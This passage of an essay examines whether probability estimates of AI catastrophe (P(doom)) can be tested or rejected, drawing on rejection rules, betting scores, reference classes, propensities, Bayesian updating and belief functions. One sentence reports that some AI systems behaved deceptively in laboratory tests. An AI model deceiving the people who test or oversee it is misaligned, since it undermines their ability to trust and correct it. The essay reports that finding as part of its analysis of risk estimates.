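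The main objection concerns the choice of statistic. Neyman raised it in 1952, and the philosopher Michael Redhead developed it in 1974 in response to rules like Gillies's. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a measurement follows a bell curve, and a tester will reject the hypothesis if the measurement is far out in either tail. A critic can convert each measurement into a new number by finding its percentile on the curve, adding 50 percentage points (starting again from 0 after 100) and reading off the value at the new percentile. If the hypothesis is true, the new number follows exactly the same bell curve, but measurements from the middle of the original curve are now in the tails. A critic who applies the same rule to the new number will therefore reject the hypothesis after ordinary measurements and accept it after extreme ones.

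For any measurement, the critic can construct a statistic that leads to rejection by changing the number of percentage points added. Every such statistic meets Gillies's conditions. As Genin puts it, rival conventions can therefore give conflicting verdicts on every sample, so requiring both a small probability and a low ratio doesn't single out one rule.

The economist Max Albert replied that real measurements are never continuous. Instruments round their readings, so only finitely many readings are possible, each with its own probability. Relabeling the readings does not change those probabilities, so the critic's trick fails. Genin does not adopt this solution, because scientists commonly treat their variables as continuous. Albert's reply also lets the tester decide how coarsely to round, and this choice can change which results look improbable.

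A yes-or-no event avoids much of this trouble, because relabelling "it happened" and "it didn't happen" changes nothing. People could still divide the event into finer descriptions, such as a catastrophe in a particular month with a particular cause. Each would be less probable than the whole event, so people have to agree on the description beforehand.

Genin suggests asking which hypotheses can be refuted at all, rather than when data have refuted one. Under one of the paper's definitions, a hypothesis is statistically falsifiable if, for any error rate above zero, some method wrongly rejects it no more often than that and, if it is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as the sample grows. "This coin is fair" qualifies because people can keep tossing it. Genin proves that several stricter and looser definitions cover exactly the same hypotheses, which removes some of the arbitrariness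 that Neyman and Redhead exposed. But all the definitions depend on samples that can grow. An unrepeatable event gives a sample of one, so a claim about its probability would not be falsifiable in this sense even if everyone accepted a convention for rejecting it.

### A long run of different problems

A low error rate seems to require a series of tests. Fisher objected that Neyman and Pearson's theory assumed "repeated sampling from the same population", which he thought suited factories but not science. Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, illustrates the factory case with a quality controller who measures the brightness of 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000. The controller knows what it would mean to draw another sample from the same batch. But a psychologist who tests first-year students at one university doesn't know whether the relevant population is those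 students, all psychology students or young people in general, and so can't be sure what would count as repeating the test.

Pearson replied that the repetitions can be imaginary. Spanos (2014), in *Jerzy Neyman and his Enduring Legacy*, similarly says that the long run requires "repeatability in principle, not over time". A computer can generate 100,000 samples from a statistical model in moments and count how often the test goes wrong. This works for any event that someone has modelled, including one that will happen only once. But the resulting error rate is only as good as the model, which is a guess if nobody knows how to model the event.

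Neyman argued in 1977 that the long run can consist of all the different tests a researcher carries out, each on its own problem and with its own rejection level, so no test has to be repeated. The researcher's rate of wrongly rejecting true hypotheses will then be close to the average of those levels. If an analyst tests 300 unrelated true hypotheses, 100 at the 10% level and 200 at the 1% level, the analyst can expect about 10 wrong rejections from the first group and 2 from the second, for a total of 12, or 4% of the tests.

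A rejection rule could cover one-off events if an analyst applied it as a policy across many different events. The analyst could decide to reject any stated probability of 1% or less if the event then happens, and apply this rule to forecasts of elections, floods, bank failures and wars. If every stated probability the analyst examines is right, the analyst will wrongly reject at most about 1% of them over a long career. One of these forecasts could be about an AI catastrophe.

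Rubin objects that scientists want to know the error rate of a specific test of a specific hypothesis, not a colleague's average error rate. The average would stay the same if all the mistakes were in one field. It also counts wrongly rejecting a sound estimate of nuclear risk the same as wrongly rejecting a batch of light bulbs. And the observed rate will be close to the average only if the errors are largely independent. If an analyst tests fifty forecasts that all rest on one mistaken assumption, the errors do not have fifty separate chances to even out.

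Neyman's policy is still useful to an institution that must act on many forecasts and can tolerate a known share of mistakes. It gives the institution a reason to follow the rule, but no reason to believe that the rule is right about the forecast that matters most to the institution. Mayo and Spanos (2006) want error rates to provide such a reason. On their account, as Genin summarises it, a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the hypothesis been false. The error rates then describe how good this particular test was at exposing a mistake. This better justifies a verdict on one hypothesis, but it requires a test with a good chance of detecting the mistake.

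### Testing by betting

Shafer's alternative is to test a forecaster with imaginary bets. He developed the method in a 2021 paper and condensed it into a few principles in a short later article, *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*. The forecaster can be a person, a theory or an AI system. The tester treats the forecaster's probability as an offer to bet at the corresponding odds. The betting score, or e-value, is the factor by which the tester multiplies the stake, and a large score discredits the forecaster.

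Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 5% chance. Then a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.05, so a tester who spends a stake of 1 on these tickets ends up with 20 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. The tester can also bet part of the stake on the event and the rest against it. If p is the forecaster's probability and q is the share of the stake bet on the event, the betting score is q/p if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

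| Share of the stake on the event | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

If the forecaster's 5% is right, the average score is 1 however the tester divides the stake. For example, a tester who puts everything on the event has a 5% chance of scoring 20 and a 95% chance of scoring 0. Because scores can't be negative, a score of 20 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 20, or the average would be above 1. A betting score of 20 is thus comparable to rejection at the 5% level. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) treats Cournot's principle as the special case in which the tester puts the whole stake on one event of probability α and wins 1/α if it happens.

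The lottery objection is easy to answer here, because a tester must bet before the outcome and can't collect on a ticket picked after the draw. A tester who bets on one ticket out of a million and wins has a score of a million. A tester who buys every ticket to be sure of winning spends the whole stake and gets exactly that amount back.

Shafer adds rules to stop the tester from overstating the evidence. A tester who makes several bets with separate stakes must report the total payout divided by the total stakes, not just the best result. If twenty people each stake 1 on a different outcome with a probability of 5%, and exactly one of the outcomes must occur, one person will score 20, but the group will score 1. In a series of bets, the tester may use only what remains of the original stake. Only the final capital counts, so a tester who was once ahead by a factor of 50 and then lost it all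 has not discredited the forecaster.

In return, the tester may decide along the way whether to continue and what to bet on next. The classical form of Cournot's principle does not allow this, and experimenters have gone wrong by doing it with ordinary tests. In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory tested people for extrasensory perception, stopped testing each subject once that person's success rate looked statistically significant, and then combined the results. Even someone who is only guessing will have lucky stretches, and a laboratory that stops during one will record it as evidence. A bettor can stop at a lucky moment too, but if the forecaster is right, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times the stake is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on.

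### One bet or many

Shafer explicitly includes a forecaster who gives a probability for a single event. The tester may bet on either side of it, and the principle does not require another event of the same kind. Shafer also does not ask whether the probability is a frequency, a propensity or a credence. The test concerns only whether the forecasts are good relative to the tester's knowledge and skill. A person who reports a degree of belief about AI catastrophe has therefore offered odds that others can bet against, even if Popper would have dismissed the number as metaphysical.

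However, Shafer's justification for relying on a single bet is modest. He treats his principle as fundamental and does not derive it from a theory of what probabilities are. He appeals to common ideas, such as that someone who keeps losing money betting on a subject is not much of an expert on it. He gives no fixed score that should discredit a forecaster. The threshold depends partly on the reputations of the people involved, and "cautious betting based on expertise and extending over many rounds" is more persuasive than a careless bet.

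The calculation alone does not explain this preference. If the forecaster's odds are right, a score of 20 has a probability of at most 5%, whether it comes from one bet or from fifty. The difference is how well the score separates knowledge from luck. A person who stakes everything on a number from a dream will also score 20 one time in twenty. After a single win, other people can judge whether the tester knew something only by looking at the tester's reasons for the bet.

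Over many rounds, the tester has to keep finding mistakes in the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. A tester who bet 60% of the current capital on each event and 40% against it would finish with about 430 times the original stake. No single round could have raised the capital by more than a fifth, so the gain came from a tendency that persisted through the series, which anyone can confirm by checking the bets one by one.

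Betting over many rounds also lets a tester learn something when the bets fail. Under Shafer's disciplined version of Cournot's principle, if a forecaster has consistently withstood a betting strategy, you may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar one in the future. Shafer describes this as a form of induction, the assumption that the future will be like the past. A forecaster who has survived one bet on one event has almost no track record, so a tester who loses that bet has no good reason to trust the forecaster's next probability.

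## What a probability of one unrepeatable event claims

Shafer's betting test works the same way whatever a probability means. But a rule can reject only what someone has claimed, so the meaning determines what a forecaster has to give up after losing the bet. "There is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100" could be a claim about how often catastrophe happens in similar cases, about a tendency in the world as it is now, or about the speaker's state of mind.

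### Counting similar cases

The London merchant John Graunt published a probability of the first kind in 1662. From parish death records, he calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that if Graunt had doubled this figure, the mistake would have been visible in the registers. The reference class was clear, and anyone could repeat the count.

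The ideal reference class for AI catastrophe would be civilisations that built AI more capable than themselves, but nobody has a completed case to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists three substitutes that people have tried: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths.

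The three classes give very different numbers. More than 99% of all the species that ever lived are extinct, but that figure doesn't cover a set period. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any given century is about one in 10,000. Neither the spread of farming nor the industrial revolution wiped out humanity, so the frequency in the second class is zero out of a handful. No industrial accident has killed close to a tenth of humanity, so the frequency in the third class is zero out of thousands.

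People can also pick a narrower class. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project seem to have done something like this. According to Lohn, the concerned group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics gave weight to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen. Both precedents are real, but the two groups could not learn which kind AI belongs to by counting more cases of either.

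In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, and that AI differs from other subjects in degree. Past tosses are a very reliable guide to a coin's probability of landing heads. For car accidents, they suggest, estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can tolerate. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belonged to several useful classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are a far worse guide to AI extinction. In their view, none of the proposed classes provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is slightly too strong, because the extinctions that humans have caused are some guide to what might follow a loss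 of control, though at most they could be used to estimate the probability of that step.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that people who reject the frequency reading still face this difficulty: "the reference class problem is your problem too". According to the Cosmos Institute essay's account of his argument, people must decide what kind of event something is before they can give it a probability. AI extinction could be a case of a new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe for a species, or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Someone who thinks in propensities has to specify the set-up, such as whether there are new laws on AI. Someone can report a credence without naming a class, but will probably need one to explain why the figure is 10% and not 1%.

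### A tendency in a single situation

Popper held the frequency reading in 1934 and gave it up in the 1950s, partly because of single cases. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the series is about 1/4, but the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is still 1/6. Popper concluded that the probability is a propensity of the conditions that produce the throw. In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (2006), Rosenthal finds two accounts in Popper's work of how a propensity shows itself, one in long-run frequencies and the other in the outcome of a single trial. Suárez writes in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* (2014) that Popper later settled on a single-case version.

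On the single-case version, "10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100" describes a tendency of the present world, much as "fragile" describes a glass that nobody has dropped. If that tendency is 2%, anyone who says 10% is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. Suárez notes that this version avoids the reference class problem, because the probability belongs to the event's own set-up, whatever class people put it in. But people who want to estimate the probability still have to decide which past cases to learn from. If the present state of the world already determines whether a catastrophe will happen, the propensity is either 0% or 100%, and every number in between is wrong.

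In *Varieties of propensity*, Gillies (2000) argued for a long-run theory, which ascribes propensities only to repeatable conditions. As Suárez explains it, he objected that single-case propensities are metaphysical and not scientific. When a coin lands heads, the result could equally well have come from a propensity of 30%, 50% or 90%, and nobody can observe the propensity except through its outcomes. Any series of further tosses is also consistent with each of these values.

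The two theories differ because of repetition, not because of that last point, which Popper had already conceded for all probabilities. Popper still maintained in 1990 that frequencies could test a propensity. They can test a coin's propensity because each toss repeats the conditions of the last one closely enough for people to assume that the propensity stays the same. But the world of 2026 will not recur, so nobody can collect frequencies for it. Gillies held that the probability of a single event can only be subjective. His falsifying rule would still work arithmetically on one trial, but in his view there would be no objective probability for it to reject.

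Suárez thinks the long-run theory is unstable because it is unclear how long a series must be, and because there is no good reason to ascribe the propensity to the series if the conditions explain the frequency. Suárez would ascribe propensities to the set-up and treat probabilities as separate things that propensities give rise to. A situation that occurs only once could then have a real tendency towards catastrophe, but there would still be no way to test the figure of 10%.

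People may not be entitled to assume that an unrepeatable event has a definite probability. Shafer contrasts Popper with Kolmogorov on this point. Popper supposed that every set-up, repeatable or not, gives its outcomes definite probabilities. Kolmogorov thought that an uncertain event may have no definite probability, and that people who assume it has one must justify the assumption case by case.

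People can justify a probability for an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, even though no human has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts depends on their size in a regular way, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help estimate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities obtained this way. They argue that nothing similar is available for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and government instead of a purely physical system. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show how likely people are to lose control of AI.

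A probability for an unprecedented, terminal event can therefore be well founded. The problem with the figures for AI is that nobody has a tested theory connecting what people can observe to the event.

Rosenthal raises a more basic objection, which applies to coins as well. A fair die could land on six every time, so a propensity of 1/6 can only mean that the die will *probably* show a six in about a sixth of the throws. Popper wanted propensities to explain what probability is, but the explanation uses the idea of probability again. If Rosenthal is right, saying that the world has a 10% tendency towards catastrophe only repeats the claim that the probability is 10%.

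Rosenthal considers it more promising to start from credences, or degrees of belief, as the philosophers Hugh Mellor and David Lewis did. On their approach, an objective chance is whatever in the world makes a certain degree of belief the right one to have. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, anyone who knew this ought to be 10% confident that it will happen. Rosenthal objects that this tells us nothing else about chances and leaves it unclear how anything in nature could determine what people ought to believe.

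### Can a credence be wrong?

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that a P(doom) is an empty number because it is only a credence. The argument has five steps:

1. Every P(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures the speaker's degree of belief.
2. Subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another.
3. People can therefore hold any P(doom) without breaking a rule, whatever the world is like.
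4. A number that doesn't have to match the world can't be wrong about it.
5. A claim that can't be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it.

The first step describes the figures in circulation fairly well, and Hinton's remark about wild guesses supports it.

The second step is true only on the most permissive view of credences. A person who knows that a die is fair could be 90% confident of a six and 10% confident of the other five numbers together. Those credences are consistent, but Lewis would call them unreasonable because they don't match the known chance. His stricter standard helps little with AI catastrophe because nobody knows the chance, so the third step is nearly true in practice.

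The fourth step is correct in a narrow sense, since "I am 10% confident" is false only if the speaker misreports their confidence. But a credence can be closer to the truth or further from it. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, someone who was 99% confident that one would was much further off than someone who was 10% confident.

The fifth step is the weakest. A doctor who says "I'm 90% sure your wrist is broken" is reporting a state of mind, but the patient also learns about the wrist, because the doctor's confidence depends on the X-ray. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts this for superforecasters. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because about 17% of the events they rate at 17% happen. The essay denies that such a track record is any guide to an unprecedented event.

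The essay argues that no one's confidence about AI catastrophe depends on the facts in the way the doctor's confidence depends on the X-ray. Its best argument is a comparison with COVID-19. If an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that the disease killed 10% of the people it infected, when the true figure was about 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the error. Researchers could put the data into models and check those models against deaths. AI researchers have found that some AI systems behave deceptively in laboratory tests, but they have no model for calculating a probability of extinction from that finding. Someone can replace one imagined route to catastrophe with another and raise their estimate from 5% to 7.5% without any data contradicting them.

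A figure could still match the true risk by luck. The essay calls such a figure a "Gettier probability", after the philosopher Edmund Gettier's cases of justified beliefs that are true only by accident.

### Revising a credence instead of rejecting it

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise in the light of evidence, reply that a credence was never the kind of thing to reject. They revise it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

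new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the event will happen ÷ probability of the evidence if it won't)

A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If evidence is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9 and the credence rises to 25%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower it from 10% to about 3.6%. A Bayesian never has to declare the old figure false when updating it. Only credences of 0% and 100% can't change, because odds of zero for or against an event stay at zero when multiplied, so Bayesians usually advise against them.

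This procedure doesn't guarantee that people who disagree will reach agreement. The sceptics at 0.1% have odds of 1 to 999, and the concerned group at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which are 333 times as high. If both groups interpret a piece of evidence in the same way, they multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 333. Evidence strong enough to raise the sceptics' credence to 25% would raise the concerned group's to about 99%. Their credences would end up close only if the evidence became overwhelming in one direction.

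Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities must agree if their current credences are common knowledge among them. But the two groups didn't start from the same probabilities. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that such theorems can't settle disputes over P(doom), because real people don't meet their conditions.

Bayesians can also score credences once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens by the deadline, a forecast of 25% will score 0.0625 and a forecast of 0.1% will score 0.000001. If one does happen, they will score about 0.56 and 0.998. Either way, one forecast scores better than the other, but there is no threshold a forecast must meet to be acceptable.

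The most important part of the reply is that people have to decide now whether to take precautions, even if they decline to state a probability. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent the catastrophe, and the harm from the catastrophe would be 100 times what the measure costs. The measure is then worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. People whose credences are 10% and 25% can agree to pay for it without settling which of them is right, while someone at 0.1% would refuse.

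However, the same arithmetic can give an untested number great influence. If people value the harm at a billion times the measure's cost, a credence just above one in a billion is enough to justify the measure, and nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is one in a billion or one in a trillion. This is a version of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates every other consideration. The Cosmos Institute essay says that people should either treat P(doom) as a rough heuristic and stop multiplying by it, or treat it as a serious input to policy and hold it to the standards for one.

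A rough number is good enough when it lies far from the threshold, as 10% and 25% do when the threshold is 1%. For AI, however, informed people's credences lie on both sides of many plausible thresholds. The essay draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they can't. It recommends treating AI as a case of uncertainty and notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and set thresholds of observable harm for doing more. Still, officials who spend more on pandemics than on asteroids have made a judgement about likelihood, even if they never wrote it down.

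### What a government may do with the number

AI as Normal Technology argues that a government needs more justification than a private person does to act on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have nothing in principle against giving probabilities to unique events, and that better evidence could change their minds about AI. But they think a government that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a reason, unlike someone who bets on the Kentucky Derby, because the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a restriction on "open" AI models, which anyone can download and run. People would lose the benefits of those models because of a speculative risk.

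Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They think the first two fail for AI catastrophe. They also reject personal judgement as a substitute, because it only spares forecasters from explaining where their numbers come from.

They support this with the tournament that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The middle half of the superforecasters' ran from almost zero to 1%. The participants had months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds. In their written reasons, they speculated a lot about what AI might do but gave no quantitative models of how it might lead to disaster.

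Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Other factors might lead forecasters to underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

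Defenders of forecasting answer that every policy, including leaving AI alone, rests on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement of probability without a number. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on AI as Normal Technology, asking how anyone could be confident of this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. Defenders add that people understand words such as "negligible" very differently, so numbers help expose disagreements. If someone moves from 10% to 20% after a serious accident, others can see how much weight they give the accident. And an uncertain estimate of a large risk may matter more to a government than a reliable estimate of a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids.

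These are good reasons for forecasters to state numbers, but they don't show that a government may coerce people based on those numbers, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor denied. The stronger reply is that their standard should apply in both directions. If a government lets companies build something that might kill everyone, the people at risk could also demand a reason that they can't reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor treat unrestricted development as the default and require justification for any departure from it. People who think the companies are imposing a risk on everyone else will not accept that default, and no probability can settle which side is right.

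Another reader questions what a P(doom) refers to. The chance of an asteroid disaster can be stated on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI risk has no such natural baseline, because it exists only if people build the systems, and companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. A P(doom) of 10% may therefore already account for whatever precautions the forecaster expects. Two people who agree about the technology could give 5% and 20% because one expects strict laws and the other doesn't. A government deciding whether to pass a law can't use a single P(doom) to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without that law.

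### Separate measures for evidence and ignorance

Lohn suggests that policymakers go on asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1:

- C is certainty that the catastrophe will occur.
- N is certainty that it won't.
- I is ignorance, which is whatever remains.

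In the branch of mathematics that Lohn draws on, C is called Belief. Plausibility is 1 − N, or everything the evidence against the event does not rule out. Lohn calculates the ordinary probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

For the die with one star, two blank sides and three unseen ones, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the formula gives the familiar 1/3 as the probability of a star. Lohn also uses invented numbers to show that the sceptics' and the concerned group's probabilities could differ by a factor of 250 even if both groups had the same Belief.

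| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Catastrophe, sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe, concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the two groups would agree on how much evidence there is for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this was the case, since the two groups found different arguments convincing, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

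For the die, the new measures are easier to refute than a probability in one respect. A belief of 1/6 rests on the claim that at least one side has a star, which anyone can check by looking. If the star turns out to be a smudge, that observation logically contradicts the claim, so there is no need for a rejection rule or a roll of the die.

In another respect, Belief and Plausibility are harder to refute. Suppose the star is real and you now look at the three hidden sides. Anywhere from none to three of them will have stars, so the true chance of rolling a star will be somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Any result will be consistent with the Belief and Plausibility you started with, but the estimate of 1/3 will be wrong unless exactly one hidden side has a star. Popper preferred claims that rule out more, and by that standard 1/3 is the better claim. The concerned group's invented figures, a Belief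 of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, would rule out almost nothing.

Nobody can examine the unseen evidence about AI risk or say how much there is, so an expert who claims to have 0.2% of the relevant evidence is guessing at the total. Analysts also have to choose how to combine experts' judgments, and Lohn shows how much that choice affects the result. Two independent experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3%. Dempster's rule drops the conflict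 and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they sum to 1, which gives 4.2%.

An analyst who dislikes one result can therefore switch to another method, unless everyone has agreed on the method beforehand. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Lohn recommends them mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly about risk. But an expert who says that C is 0.05 should be able to name the findings behind it when critics ask, and other researchers can try to reproduce those findings. If they can't, the expert ought to lower C, although none of Lohn's rules determines by how much.

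## What one yes-or-no outcome can reject

Rejection rules give a more definite result than Lohn's measures, but only if the forecaster accepts a test in advance. Vovk (2018), in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, distinguishes predictions that are decisions, which can be good or bad but never true or false, from predictions that are statements about reality, which other people can test and reject. Vovk argues that people who issue statements should agree beforehand on how others will test them, because this gives the statements their empirical meaning. For a stated probability of catastrophe, the agreement has to specify the event, the deadline and the rejection level.

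Suppose a forecaster has agreed to all of this, and suppose for now that somebody will be there to record the result either way.

### Which figures a tester can reject

By the deadline, the catastrophe has either happened or not. "Survival" here means that the deadline passes without it. If the stated probability p is right, catastrophe has a probability of p and survival has a probability of 1 − p. A tester who works at rejection level α may reject p after an outcome only if p made that outcome improbable enough, which gives two conditions:

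- After a catastrophe, the tester may reject p only if p is at most α.
- After survival, the tester may reject p only if 1 − p is at most α, which means that p is at least 1 − α.

With the usual level of 0.05, the verdicts are as follows.

| Stated probability | Verdict after catastrophe | Verdict after survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Reject | Keep |
| 10% | Keep | Keep |
| 25% | Keep | Keep |
| 95% | Keep | Reject |
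| 99.9% | Keep | Reject |

At the 0.05 level, the tester cannot reject any figure between 5% and 95%, whatever happens. Most of the figures in circulation are in this range, including those of Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Turner. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, gives "about a 50% chance we all die", which is also in the range. Even a very pessimistic figure can escape rejection. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who now runs a healthcare company, gives an 85% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050. If people are still alive then, Critch will have given that outcome a 15% chance, which is too high for rejection.

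People often ignore this when they grade forecasts. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* checks a collection of dated predictions about AI. One gave a 60% chance that during 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. No model did, and jessicata marked the prediction "False", even though the forecaster had given that result a 40% chance.

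A range may be easier or harder to test than a single number. To reject Hubinger's "over 10%", a tester would have to reject every figure from 10% to 100%, and no outcome allows that. An upper limit is easier to reject. Harford reports that a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts, puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. If AI did kill that many people by then, a tester could reject the whole range.

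The Cosmos Institute essay is therefore right about its example of 30%, which no outcome would lead a tester to reject at the usual level. But if forecasts of 95% and 50% have the same deadline, survival would lead the tester to reject 95% and keep 50%, although the essay says no outcome could settle a disagreement between people who hold those figures. A catastrophe would lead the tester to keep both.

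A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% doesn't need a rejection rule if the forecaster means that the event is impossible or certain. Once people agreed on what "doom" meant, a catastrophe would contradict Andreessen's 0% as directly as a black swan contradicts "All swans are white".

Statisticians can extend the rule to figures in the middle with a randomised test. A tester could agree to reject a forecast of 10% if the catastrophe happens and a fair coin then lands heads. If the 10% is right, both will happen with probability 5%, so the test meets the limit. But after a catastrophe, the rejection would depend entirely on a coin toss that has nothing to do with AI.

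### Why the level matters so much

In a very long series, the choice of ε, the probability that scientists decide to neglect, hardly changes which results lead to rejection, so Popper could treat that choice as unimportant.

With one event, the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. If the stated probability is 10%, the frequency differs from it by 0.1 after survival and by 0.9 after a catastrophe. A tester who tolerates a deviation of 0.2 and one who tolerates 0.8 will both reject the figure after a catastrophe and keep it after survival, so ε is 10% for both. A smaller ε would require tolerating a deviation of 0.9, and then no outcome would lead to rejection.

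The verdict on many figures therefore depends on the level. After survival, a tester could reject Critch's 85% at a level of 0.2. At 0.01, the tester would have to keep even 95% and could reject only figures of 99% or more. People who already know which figure is under test can choose a level that protects it from rejection or exposes it, and there is no large sample to make that choice harmless.

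A rejection also gives little guidance on what to believe instead. After a catastrophe, a tester at the 0.05 level can rule out probabilities of 5% or less, but everything above 5% remains possible. After survival, everything from 0% to just under 95% remains possible.

### How often the test would expose a mistake

For one event, the power of a test against a rival figure is just the rival's probability for the outcome that leads to rejection.

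Rejecting a stated 95% probability of catastrophe after survival is a good test for one that uses a single observation. If the true probability is 10%, the tester will catch the mistake 90% of the time. If it is 50%, the tester will catch it half the time.

The test of a low figure is much weaker. Suppose the stated probability is 0.4% and the true one is 25%. The tester can reject 0.4% only after a catastrophe, so the chance of detecting the error is only 25%. The tester will therefore usually fail to reject a figure that is far too low, unless catastrophe is more likely than not. Survival would also be little evidence for the low figure, because it was likely even if the true probability was 25%.

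No test of this kind can reject a stated probability of 10% or 25%, even if the true probability is 0.001% or 99%.

### What a bet would pay

Shafer's betting score measures how strongly an outcome counts against a probability claim, while the rejection rule only determines whether to reject the claim. The table shows the score of a tester who bets the whole stake on one outcome that then occurs.

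| Stated probability | Score for a correct bet on catastrophe | Score for a correct bet on survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 250 | 1.004 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 1.001 | 1,000 |

A score of 20 or more corresponds to rejection at the 0.05 level, so the results match those in the earlier table. But the scores also distinguish between claims that the rule treats alike. Survival to 2050 would give a score of 6.7 against Critch's 85%, which is a poor result for Critch even though it is below 20. It would give a score of only 1.11 against a 10% claim with the same deadline, and hardly anyone would think less of a forecaster for that.

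The score of 10 for a catastrophe that someone put at 10% also shows that reporting only "keep" can be misleading. The tester keeps the 10%, even though forecasts of 50% or 90% would have done much better.

### Comparing two forecasters

Two forecasters who disagree are easier to judge than one alone, because each forecast can be compared with the other. The tester divides the probability one forecaster gave the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics' forecast was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

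- If humanity survives, the ratio is 0.999 to 0.75, which favours the sceptics by 1.33 to 1.
- If the catastrophe happens, the ratio is 0.25 to 0.001, which favours the concerned group by 250 to 1.

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups would be 57% confident in the sceptics after survival and 99.6% confident in the concerned group after a catastrophe. A catastrophe would therefore be much stronger evidence than survival, but both groups consider survival more likely, so both should expect to learn little by the deadline about which of them was right.

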